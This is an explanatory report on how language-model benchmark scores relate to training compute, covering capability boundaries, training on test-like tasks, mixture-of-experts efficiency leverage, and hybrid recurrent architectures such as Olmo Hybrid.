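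Phi-1.5, from Microsoft, is the most extreme case, matching Llama-2 7B on MMLU with about 1/70 of the compute. But the 6ND estimate leaves out the compute that other models used to write part of its training text. Its training was also narrow. On XWinograd, a multilingual test where guessing earns 50%, it scores 51%, compared with 75% for Llama-2 7B.

The way BLOOM's developers split compute between parameters and text doesn't explain its low scores. The refitted Chinchilla formula, which uses only model size and token count, predicts a slightly lower loss for BLOOM than for Llama-2 7B (1.99 against 2.05). Something else about how BLOOM was built must explain the scores. The multilingual training text seems the most likely cause, since nearly all of these tests are in English.

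### How far the pattern depends on the models and tests

Principal component analysis results depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge. Their models differ in compute by a factor of nearly 50,000. Over that range, the large models outscore the tiny ones on almost every benchmark, so a strong general component is bound to appear. It would probably be weaker among ten leading models from the same year.

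The same problem affects the correlations between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data. Some tests cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Some of these comparisons use only five models.

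Benchmarks can also overlap in content. Three of Ruan and colleagues' eight tests measure common sense, and XWinograd uses the same kind of puzzle as one of those three. Four similar tests will produce a large shared component. If more of the eight tests had covered mathematics and programming, the first component might have been smaller and the second larger.

The team also couldn't check whether closed models follow the second equation, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2. It could predict GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, from models that scored much lower, but only because the third equation doesn't require compute. The straight lines within families were therefore found only for open models, mostly from 2022 to early 2024.

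### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

A developer with a fixed budget may care less about the average model than about what a good one can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 that the team ran itself. Most of the existing evaluations came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. Nearly all the models had been post-trained, and the team matched each to its base model's pretraining compute.

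For each benchmark, they looked for the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall below. They call this the capability boundary and describe it with an S-shaped curve,

q(C) = y₀ + H·σ(a + b log₁₀ C),

where y₀ is the floor, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above.

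The best score at each level of compute is a less reliable guide than a 98% boundary because it tends to rise with the number of models tested, even if models aren't getting any better. Cheating and accidents can also distort it. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Such outliers have little effect on a 98% boundary.

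These are the estimated boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOP, from a fit to all the leaderboard periods together:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% |
| BBH | A mixed set of hard reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with harder questions than MMLU | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | 54% |
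| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The team then tested whether boundaries fitted to earlier models held for later ones. They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each, and used each period to predict the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is wide, because only 2% of models should be above the boundary and an error of two points can mean that 4% were, or none.

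Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve's error on new models was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat boundary that ignores compute. Taking compute into account therefore reduced the error by about two-fifths.

Mathematics was the main exception. On MATH Level 5, more new models beat the old boundary than expected, especially in the earliest comparison. There was a similar but smaller drift on IFEval.

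To test the boundaries over a longer period, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 models from April 2024 to March 2026 that had never been on the leaderboard. The old boundaries stayed above the best scores on most tasks, again with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5. But a boundary that was far too high would also pass this test. And of the 1,346 new models broken down by base model, at least 1,051 used a base from 2024 or earlier, such as Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5. The result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning old base models did not push scores above the boundaries on most tasks, but weaker evidence about new pretraining methods.

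The mathematics boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end and changed little for models trained with less compute, which resembles a change in slope more than an offset. A separate fit used model size and release date in place of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable MATH Level 5 score in that fit rose from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest, and the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this comes from longer training, because the fit held model size constant, not compute. But a model of that size reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about 13 trillion tokens, so the table's 54% for mathematics is probably too low for current methods.

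### Why the best score follows compute more closely than a typical base score

Among base models, a larger training run often gives a lower score than a smaller one from another family. Zhang and colleagues found that the best post-trained scores rise with compute much more consistently.

Part of the reason is that a base model's score depends both on what the model has learned and on how well it can apply that on the test. A model trained only to continue text may have learned the answer to a question but fail to give it in the required form. Post-training largely removes the variation caused by such failures. Accordingly, the gap between base models and the boundary was large on IFEval and MATH Level 5, where post-training helps a lot, and small on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge from pretraining.

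Selection probably helps as well. Developers fine-tune a popular base model hundreds of times, and the leaderboard's first period alone contained 167 models built on Llama 3 8B. The boundary depends only on the best few of these, which show what the base model can do with a good recipe. A base model's own score is a single result that reflects all the peculiarities of its recipe.

The boundary predicts only how well a model could score at a given level of compute, not how well a developer's next model will score. Most models at that level score lower. The boundary may also be too low where few people have tried to get the most out of a base model.

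Zhang and colleagues caution that a new kind of architecture or recipe could raise the attainable score at the same compute. Their method would detect this only afterwards, when too many new models exceeded the old boundary, and they would then have to refit the curve. This has already happened in mathematics, and a forecaster could not have predicted the size of the shift from the earlier data.

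They also repeated the principal component analysis on their own data. Three components again accounted for nearly all the variation, about 95%, but only the first had a boundary that clearly rose with compute. The boundaries of the other two were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues had found that all three generally rise with compute within a family. Both results can be true if the second and third components depend mainly on choices that differ between families, such as how much code is in the training text.

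### Closed models and GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI has estimated how accuracy changes with training compute for leading models, including some closed ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that level, most models do no better than chance, and some do worse because they answer in the wrong format. On MATH Level 5, accuracy rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

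The newest models the analysis names came out in January 2025, so the trend mostly describes models from 2023 and 2024. The analysis leaves out OpenAI's o1 and many other top performers because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. The missing models include the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On MATH Level 5, o1-mini scored 81%, while Llama 3.1 405B, which had one of the largest known amounts of training compute, scored 45%. The 12-point figure therefore can't be applied to reasoning models.

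Even for ordinary models, scores rise only 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so small differences in score correspond to very large differences in compute. Doubling compute adds less than four points, about the size of the random error in many of the individual scores. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 33% on GPQA Diamond with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released a year later, scored 43% with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Based on the trend, GPT-4 should have scored about 14 points higher than DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but it scored 10 points lower. That 24-point miss is equivalent to a hundredfold error in compute.

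For closed models, the compute numbers are often guesses. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a more than fivefold range. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a press report that training cost less than 20 million euros, then assumed a rental price and a utilization rate for the chips. The estimate for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, relies on a speculative parameter count and could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

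Zhang and colleagues also fitted their boundary to public results for frontier models. The boundary rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, but showed no relation to compute on MATH Level 5 or on a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. So by early 2026, compute still helped predict a leading model's scientific knowledge, but was of very little use in predicting its score in competition mathematics.

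### Training on test-like tasks

Some of the differences between model families come from how much each one was trained on the test task. This means training on material similar to the test, such as other multiple-choice questions, or choosing pretraining text according to benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examine this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Many developers do it openly, and it is different from cheating, where a developer leaks the answers by training on the test questions themselves.

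The team compared 56 base models and divided them into those from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. They fitted the accuracy A with

A = r + k·max(0, log C − c₀) + n·N,

where r is the score from guessing, c₀ is the point at which scores begin to rise, and k is the slope after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so n is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Llama-2's MMLU scores, 7 points is worth nearly a doubling of compute.

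The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more, often starting at chance and improving by double digits, which suggests that the newer models had already had similar practice. The fine-tuning was tiny compared with pretraining, and for MMLU it used less than 0.01% as many tokens as Llama-2's training.

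In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the same models but changed the question format. The standard versions of HellaSwag and the science test ARC-Challenge don't show the model a list of options. They measure which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, and newer models had no significant lead on these versions. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's style, with all the options listed, newer models had a large lead. When they removed the list from MMLU, the lead there disappeared. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily have more knowledge.

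This finding bears on Ruan and colleagues' family efficiencies. Before the extra training, Qwen1.5 beat Llama-2 and Pythia on MMLU and GSM8K at every level of compute, and Pythia never rose above chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Qwen1.5's developers had included instruction data in its pretraining text, which is consistent with the table of multiples above, where Qwen1.5 leads on MMLU but lags on HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main reason one family is more "efficient" than another.

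Giving the models equal practice also made compute a better predictor of their scores. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples. The compute at which scores rose above chance fell from about 10²² FLOP to 6 × 10²⁰. Apparent progress since November 2023, measured as the area between the old and new best scores at each level of compute, fell to a sixth of its original size.

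The adjustment may go too far for mathematics. Fine-tuning on 600,000 problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the test format, so it could hide real differences between base models. And someone who wants a model to solve such problems will not mind that it learned from similar ones. The finding is most convincing for MMLU, where changing the layout of the questions was enough to remove the lead.

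*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a controlled experiment at Apple on choosing training text to suit the tests. The researchers trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. They ranked web documents by similarity to the practice questions of ten standard benchmarks, kept the top tenth, and removed text that overlapped with the actual test questions. On those benchmarks, models trained on the selected text scored as well as models trained with 2.1 times the compute on DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset, or with 4.7 times the compute on unfiltered text.

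Some of that gain is general, since models trained on text selected to resemble 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. Selecting text to resemble the ten themselves gave higher scores on them but weakened the models' broader abilities. The best share of text to keep also grew with scale, from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³, so a fixed filter's benefit on small models may not carry over to large ones. Data selection of this kind could entirely account for an unexplained twofold difference in efficiency between two model families.

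Leaked test questions are harder to rule out. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and that outsiders can't measure it without the data. As an indirect check, *Prescriptive Scaling* compared 90 results on a 2025 mathematics competition with the same models' scores on an older test, to see whether models released after the competition did suspiciously well. The difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so it neither shows leakage nor excludes a modest amount.

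Fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before each test may be the fairest way to compare families. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), and the rankings on different benchmarks agreed much better than they do without the fine-tuning. The method requires suitable practice material for every test and enough compute to fine-tune every model, and it can't easily correct for practice material that a developer keeps private.

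## How much do mixture-of-experts models shift the relation?

A mixture-of-experts model usually reaches a lower loss than a dense model trained with the same compute. Published estimates of how much compute a dense model needs to match it range from about 2 times to more than 20 times as much, so someone who knows a model's compute but not its architecture can badly misjudge its capability. The estimates agree much more closely when they are for the same number and size of experts.

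### Routing, activation ratio and granularity

In an MoE layer, a small matrix called the router turns the numbers that represent a token into one score for each expert. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts, weights their outputs by their scores and adds them up. The router is trained along with the experts, usually with a penalty for sending most tokens to the same few, because experts that receive few tokens get little training. Many recent models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

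The activation ratio is the share of a layer's experts that process each token. If one of eight experts is active, the ratio is 12.5%.

Granularity is how finely the experts are divided. Suppose a developer cuts each of those eight experts into four and has the router pick four of the 32 pieces. The layer has the same number of parameters and uses almost the same compute per token, but the router can now choose among 35,960 combinations instead of eight. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives an example with texts on three topics in three languages. A layer that uses one expert per token needs nine experts, one for each pairing of topic and language, while a layer that uses two smaller experts per token needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages.

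As the DeepSeek-V3 count showed, an MoE model's compute depends on its active parameters, not its total parameters. But two models with the same number of active parameters and the same training text can still differ in loss if one has 8 experts per layer and the other has 256.

### Does the benefit shrink as models grow?

At first it seemed to. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and fitted

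log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d,

where N is the number of active parameters and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when there are very many. Every routing method they tried beat a dense model with the same active parameters. This was true even of a fixed rule that divides a token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick one. The coefficient b is negative, so more experts mean a lower loss. But c is positive, so the effect weakens as N grows.

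The published coefficients imply that, with the best routing method, 128 experts make a model with 5 million active parameters perform like a dense model with 52 million, a 10-fold gain. The gain is 3.8-fold at 1 billion active parameters and 1.6-fold at 100 billion. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the same ratios apply to training compute. Clark and colleagues calculated that the benefit would vanish at 937 billion active parameters for this method and at about 85 billion for the other two methods.

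They also warned that the numbers applied only to training on 130 billion tokens. At that length, a model with 937 billion active parameters would be trained on 0.14 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla ratio is about 20. The forecast that gains would vanish therefore applied to models trained on far less text than would be sensible for their size.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens and also varied the size of the experts. Over 100 runs, with 64 times as many expert parameters as a token uses, gave them a version of the Chinchilla formula with granularity G added:

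L = E + (A + g/G^0.58)/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the total parameter count, and the term g/G^0.58 shrinks as the experts are divided more finely. The fitted values imply that splitting each expert into 16 improves the model about as much as doubling its training compute. With the best model size, training length and granularity for each compute budget, the gap between MoE and dense models widened with scale. The fitted law predicts that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that the factor would pass 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP.

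Many of the same researchers returned to the question a year later. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, used more than 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, and tuned the learning rate to each model's size and number of experts. Their law has the Chinchilla form for any given number of experts,

L = E + m/Nₐ^μ + n/D^ν,

where Nₐ is the number of active parameters. As the number of experts goes from 1 to 32, μ falls from 0.182 to 0.156 and ν rises from 0.197 to 0.265. In other words, a model with many experts gains less from more active parameters and more from extra text.

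This reconciles the two earlier results. The MoE advantage shrinks when the model grows and the amount of text stays fixed, as in the 2022 experiments, and widens when the text grows and the model stays fixed. A developer who allocates compute well increases both, and the two effects nearly cancel. At a given compute budget, the best MoE model also has fewer active parameters than the best dense model and is trained on more text. At 10²² FLOP, the law's optimum is 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens for a dense model, but 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens for an MoE model with 32 experts.

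In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple held compute fixed and varied the share of inactive experts. Loss fell steadily as that share rose, at about the same rate at every compute budget they tried. The same reduction in loss takes more compute to achieve at larger scale, so their result also fits with a compute saving that grows with scale. However, at equal loss, sparser models were worse at reading comprehension.

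### Efficiency leverage

The most detailed estimate of the saving comes from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, define efficiency leverage as

EL = C_dense / C_MoE,

where both models reach the same loss. This is the compute-equivalent gain of MoE over dense models. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters, after first finding good learning rates, batch sizes and splits between model size and text for each kind of model.

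They then changed one feature at a time, at budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To vary the activation ratio A, they kept the active experts the same and changed the size of the pool, which took A from 100% (a dense model) down to 0.8%. The lowest ratio always gave the lowest loss. To vary granularity, they cut the experts into smaller pieces, going from 64 experts to 512. As granularity increased, the loss fell and then rose again, reaching its minimum at a granularity of around 12. They define granularity as twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert, which gives half the value that Krajewski and colleagues' definition would for the same model. The proportion of shared experts and the placement of dense layers made little difference.

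With the fitted values filled in, their law is

EL = (1/Â)^q, where Â = A + 0.016 and

q = −1.23 + 0.076 log₁₀ C + 0.117 log₂ G − 0.017 (log₂ G)².

(The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but 10 and 2 reproduce its predictions.) The base, 1/Â, grows as the activation ratio falls. The added 0.016 limits the benefit, since Â can't go below that value however many idle experts the model has. For a dense model, A is 1 and the leverage is almost exactly 1, as it should be.

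The exponent q determines how much a given amount of sparsity helps. Its compute term makes the same architecture help more in a larger run. One granularity term increases the benefit as experts get finer, but the other reduces it by a growing amount, so their combined effect peaks at a granularity of about 11.

For an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, the formula gives a leverage of 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.2 at 10²² FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute raises leverage by about 26%. Coarser experts, with a granularity of 2, would lower the leverage at 10²² FLOP to 5.3.

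Two choices in the method make these numbers less certain. The team varied one feature at a time, which can miss interactions, such as a best granularity that depends on the activation ratio. They also modeled loss as a pure power law in compute, with no irreducible term. To find the dense model that matches a good MoE model, they had to extend the dense curve beyond its data, where a pure power law falls too fast. This probably makes dense models look better than they are and understates the leverage.

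### The test with Ling-mini-beta

Tian and colleagues tested the law by comparing two models much larger than those used to derive it. One was Ling-mini-beta, which has 384 experts in each MoE layer, 12 of which process a given token, plus one shared expert. The other was a dense model with the same type of attention.

| | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
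| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Compute by 6ND | 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Average benchmark score | 45.5 | 44.0 |

The two models performed about equally in the experiment, with final losses within about 0.01 of each other and the dense model apparently slightly ahead. Since both models saw the same text, the saving of "over 7 times" is just the ratio of their active parameters, 6.1 to 0.85.

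A gap of 0.01 in loss matters a little, because the refitted Chinchilla formula gives the same increase for a dense model of this size if it had 14% fewer parameters. If the MoE model was behind by that much, its leverage was closer to 6. The law gives about 6.5 for Ling-mini-beta's exact design and compute, so the prediction held up well in a run with 17 times the compute of the largest runs used to fit the law.

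Neither model had the best balance of size and training text for its compute. By the team's own formulas, the dense model was trained on about three times its optimal number of tokens, and Ling-mini-beta on about four times. The refitted Chinchilla formula suggests that a dense model with about 14 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with a third less compute, which would reduce Ling-mini-beta's advantage to about 5-fold. But the MoE model would also have needed less compute with a better balance, so the ratio for two well-balanced models is probably still near 7. Most developers train on more text than the optimum anyway, so the comparison is realistic.

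Loss was also the main measure, and the leverage on a particular benchmark can be quite different. The MoE model scored slightly higher on average, but it trailed by 12 points on the BBH reasoning tasks and led by 16 points on one programming test. With only one model of each kind, nobody can tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

### Why other estimates are nearer two

The scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives much smaller savings. An MoE model trained with 10²² FLOP matches a dense model trained with about twice as much compute if it has eight experts, and about 3.5 times as much if it has 32. Tian and colleagues mention an older comparison that also gives a low figure. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek model, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters while using 2.8 billion per token, a saving of about 2.5 times.

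The models behind the 2-fold figure differ from Ling-mini-beta in two main ways. One expert in eight is active, not one in 30, and each expert is as large as the feed-forward part of a dense model. In the Ant Group's terms, that is an activation ratio of 12.5% and a granularity of about 0.7. Putting these values into the leverage formula allows a direct comparison of the two laws:

| Design | Law | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
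|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 full-size experts, 1 active | Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 full-size experts, 1 active | Tian and colleagues | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 32 full-size experts, 1 active | Ludziejewski and colleagues | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 32 full-size experts, 1 active | Tian and colleagues | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 3.1% active, granularity 12 | Tian and colleagues | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |

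At 10²² FLOP the two laws nearly agree, even though different teams fitted them to different text. The 2-fold and 7-fold estimates therefore differ mostly because they describe models with different numbers and sizes of experts. Starting from eight full-size experts, a larger pool raises the leverage from 2.1 to 3.1, and finer experts then raise it to 7.2. The second increase is less certain because the Ant Group's experiments did not include experts as coarse as the full-size ones. The last column is also a long extrapolation for both laws, which are based on runs of no more than about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

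The 20-fold saving that Krajewski and colleagues predicted is probably too high. Their models were sparser than Ling-mini-beta, with one expert in 64 active, but the leverage formula still gives only a 5- or 6-fold saving for that design at 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues suspect that the training settings explain the difference, since the earlier team used the same ones in every run. Settings that suit MoE models better than dense ones would exaggerate the saving. The 2025 law supports this explanation, because it gives much lower figures after separate tuning of the learning rate.

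There may also be a limit to how many experts are useful. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites 2022 work by Barret Zoph and colleagues in which the benefit fell sharply beyond 256 experts. Ling-mini-beta performs well with 384 experts, but they are small, so the limit may depend more on the activation ratio than on the number of experts.

### Memory and communication

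When compute is the only constraint, a sparser model is nearly always better, and the best design is the sparsest one tested. Extra sparsity stops helping only when another resource is also scarce.

Memory probably limits how much compute mixture-of-experts models can save. Ling-mini-beta needs a seventh of the operations of the dense model it was compared with, but has almost three times as many weights to store. When Abnar and colleagues fixed both the total number of parameters and the compute, they found an optimal level of sparsity. Beyond it, each token got too little processing. For small models, this level was well short of the maximum.

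Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, used 446 experiments at Tencent to estimate what share of a model's parameters should be active. Taking compute into account, they recommend 5 to 9%. They calculated that loss alone is lowest at 20 to 43%, which appears to contradict the Ant Group's conclusion, but they too held total parameters fixed, so models with more active parameters also used more compute.

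A memory limit can make a dense model the best choice. According to the scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best model for a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP is dense if it must run on one 80-gigabyte chip, but has 16 experts if it can use eight such chips. At smaller budgets, MoE models can outperform dense models that take up the same memory. In one experiment with equal training compute and 1.1 billion total parameters per model, models with two and four experts beat the dense model because they used less compute per token and could therefore train on more text.

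Communication is harder to put into a formula. Developers spread the experts of a large model over many chips, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, and the chips do less useful arithmetic while they wait. Krajewski and colleagues saw a related effect on a small model, where the finest-grained experts they tried were less efficient in actual training time than somewhat coarser ones because routing took too long.

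In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) worked out what this means for a developer at Amazon who has four machines of Nvidia B200 chips for five days. Their scaling law, fitted to models with up to 79 billion total parameters, predicted the lowest loss at the highest sparsity in their data, with 98.5% of the parameters inactive. But the machines could not finish the planned 3.3 × 10²¹ operations in time if more than 96% of the parameters were inactive. When each design was limited to the operations it could complete in five days, the best one was less sparse, and its loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. In real training runs of models with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of designs by loss also reversed when the team compared them at equal hardware time instead of equal compute.

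None of this changes the loss a model reaches with a given number of operations. But it means that a 7-fold reduction in FLOP can bring a smaller reduction in time and money, and that developers will often choose less sparsity than the leverage formula implies is best. Outsiders who estimate a very sparse model's compute from chips and running time will probably overestimate it if they assume a typical utilization rate.

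### Do experts change the constant or the exponent?

Constant leverage would change the relation's offset, while leverage that grows with compute changes its slope, which requires a larger exponent for MoE models.

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, approaches this mathematically. The result is an upper bound on a model's error under idealized conditions. Up to constants and slowly varying factors, it is

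error ≤ Nₐ^(−2s/m) + Nₐ/n + R/n.

Here n is the number of training examples, s is the smoothness of the function to be learned, and m is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. The first term is the error from having too few active parameters, and the second is the error from having too little data to set them. The third is the error from routing, where R grows with the number of layers, the length of the text and k·log(eM/k), for M experts of which k are active.

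Since compute is proportional to n × Nₐ, the best balance of the first two terms makes the error fall as C^(−s/(s+m)), the same exponent the theory gives for dense models. The size of the expert pool, M, appears only inside a logarithm, so the guaranteed curves for dense and MoE models are parallel once there is enough data to make the routing term small.

This kind of bound can't settle the matter because it covers the worst case. Taken literally, it implies that extra experts make a model slightly worse, which contradicts the savings in every experiment above. Zoubeirou a Mayaki found that extra experts could raise or lower the loss in small language models. When there were at most eight times as many total experts as active ones, the loss rose with the routing term, as the theory suggests. With larger pools, the trend reversed. For four active experts, increasing the total from 16 to 64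 cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, presumably because the experts specialized in ways that a worst-case bound doesn't capture.

The empirical laws all give MoE models a slightly larger exponent than dense models. By the fitted coefficients, the difference is about 2% in Krajewski and colleagues' law at fixed granularity, 4% in Ludziejewski and colleagues' law with 32 experts, and 10% in Tian and colleagues' law for a design like Ling-mini-beta. A modest error in the fits could erase the first two differences. Still, over five orders of magnitude in compute, an exponent 4% larger raises the saving by about half, and one 10% larger more than triples it.

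Ling-mini-beta is some evidence that leverage really does grow with compute. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the most compute used to fit the law, the formula gives its design a leverage of about 5. If leverage had stayed at that level, the model would have matched a dense model with only 4.2 billion parameters, and its loss should have been nearly 0.03 worse than the 6.1-billion-parameter model's. The actual gap was 0.01 or less. But this is only one pair of models, and Ant Group has no comparable pair at the 10²⁴ FLOP or more that the largest models use.

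## How much do state-space, recurrent and hybrid designs shift the relation?

Replacing most of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones typically cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.2 to 2, which is less than a good mixture-of-experts design saves. Developers can combine the two savings because experts replace the feed-forward part of a layer and recurrent designs replace the attention part.

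Many developers now combine recurrent layers with attention. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma et al., 2026) calls hybrids the design of choice for frontier models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a very large example. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers are recurrent and the other 24 use attention, and it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active on each token.

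### Updating a fixed-size memory

The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid use a method called gated DeltaNet. From each token, the layer computes a key k, which works like an address, a value v to store at that address, and a query q, the address to read from. The memory is a matrix S, and at token t the layer updates it and reads from it as follows:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

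y_t = S_t q_t

I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer also computes from the token. α sets how much of the old memory is kept. The bracketed term removes some or all of what the memory held at address k, depending on β. The last term writes the new value there. The output y is what the memory holds at address q.

Suppose a memory has one row, S = (5, 3), so it holds 5 at address (1, 0) and 3 at address (0, 1). A token arrives with key (1, 0) and value 7. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the bracket erases the 5, leaving (0, 3), and the write changes the row to (7, 3). A later query of (0, 1) still returns 3. With β = 1, the bracket would turn the 5 into −5. Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use versions without this sign change.

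Each recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid has 30 such matrices of 96 by 192 numbers, or about 553,000 numbers, however long the text is. Each matrix can hold at most 96 keys without overlap. With more keys, a query also picks up traces of other values, which is why purely recurrent models have weak recall.

The recurrent update takes the same number of operations for every token, while attention makes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the number of operations in the recurrent update but quadruples the number of comparisons in attention.

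Merrill and colleagues give formulas for the compute used by full attention and by the recurrent update. In a layer as wide as those of Olmo 3 7B, full attention takes about 34 million multiply-and-add steps per token in a text of 8,192 tokens, and 268 million in a text of 65,536. The recurrent update takes about 7 million at any length. Most of that is overhead from processing tokens in chunks of 256 to speed up training. By these formulas, attention takes less compute than the recurrent update for texts shorter than about 1,700 tokens.

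### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The cleanest large comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, an ordinary transformer from the same institute. Both have about 7 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same settings and at about the same speed. In Olmo 3, a quarter of the layers use full attention, and the rest use sliding-window attention, which is limited to the last 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with gated DeltaNet.

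Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. It reached Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer. If compute per token is equal, the compute-equivalent gains are

1 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.54 for loss, and 1 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 for MMLU.

Olmo Hybrid is slightly larger (7.0 billion parameters against 6.8 billion), so 6ND gives 1.49 and 1.90.

The two gains differ because web-page loss averages over every token, including many that both models predict easily, while MMLU depends on factual knowledge and on handling multiple-choice questions. On six other benchmarks, the token saving ranged from 19% to 58%, which is a gain of 1.2 to 2.4. At the end of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on programming (17.1 against 19.6) and on general question answering (66.8 against 68.5), so its gain there was below 1. It overtook Olmo 3 in both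 areas after mid-training, a further training stage on more carefully chosen text. Each model was trained only once, so some of this variation is probably chance.

The lead also changed with post-training, for which the team used a recipe developed for Olmo 3. After preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the hybrid led by 4.5 points on MMLU but trailed by 12 on the BBH reasoning tasks.

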